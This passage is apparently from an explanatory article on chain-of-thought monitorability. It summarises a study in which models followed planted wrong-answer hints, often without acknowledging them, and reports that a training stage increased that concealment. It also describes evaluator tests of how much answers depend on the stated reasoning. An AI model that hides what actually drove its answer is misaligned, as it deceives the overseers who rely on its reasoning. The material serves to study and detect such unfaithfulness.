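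The original experiment tested only Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated it on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 GPQA questions that it could usually get right, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints gave the option's letter in a tag, while complex hints gave a calculation whose result identified the letter. The main measure was how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose that option with no hint.

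With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 points for GPT-OSS 120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always acknowledged them. The results support the argument, but the experiment cannot show whether models ignore complex hints because they cannot decode them silently or because they are less willing to use a hint once they have to spell out the working.

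Dhoot and colleagues also measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Necessity varied by model as well as by task. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, it was at most 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5. Necessity did not predict openness, because models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. That is reassuring about these models, but different training could remove the habit. In one family of open models, a later training stage made the model follow simple hints less often but conceal them more often when it did follow them.

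An evaluator can compare a model's benchmark scores with and without a chain of thought. If the model scores near chance when it answers directly and 85% with a chain of thought, the steps probably contain work it could not do without them. If it scores 84% directly and 85% with steps, a plausible explanation is little evidence of how the model chose its answer. In both cases, the evaluator can then replace an intermediate result with a wrong one that nothing else in the question contradicts, and see whether the answer changes to match. A cue test, which checks whether a hint changes the answer, is still necessary because the model may have started from a hint even if its answer depends on every step.

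These checks require the full reasoning text and a way to turn thinking off, and some commercial models offer neither. Evaluators can still see how the answer changes when they alter a decisive fact in the question, plant a cue, or remove the question and leave only the options. But if they have only a summary of the reasoning, they cannot tell whether a cue missing from the summary was also missing from the full reasoning.
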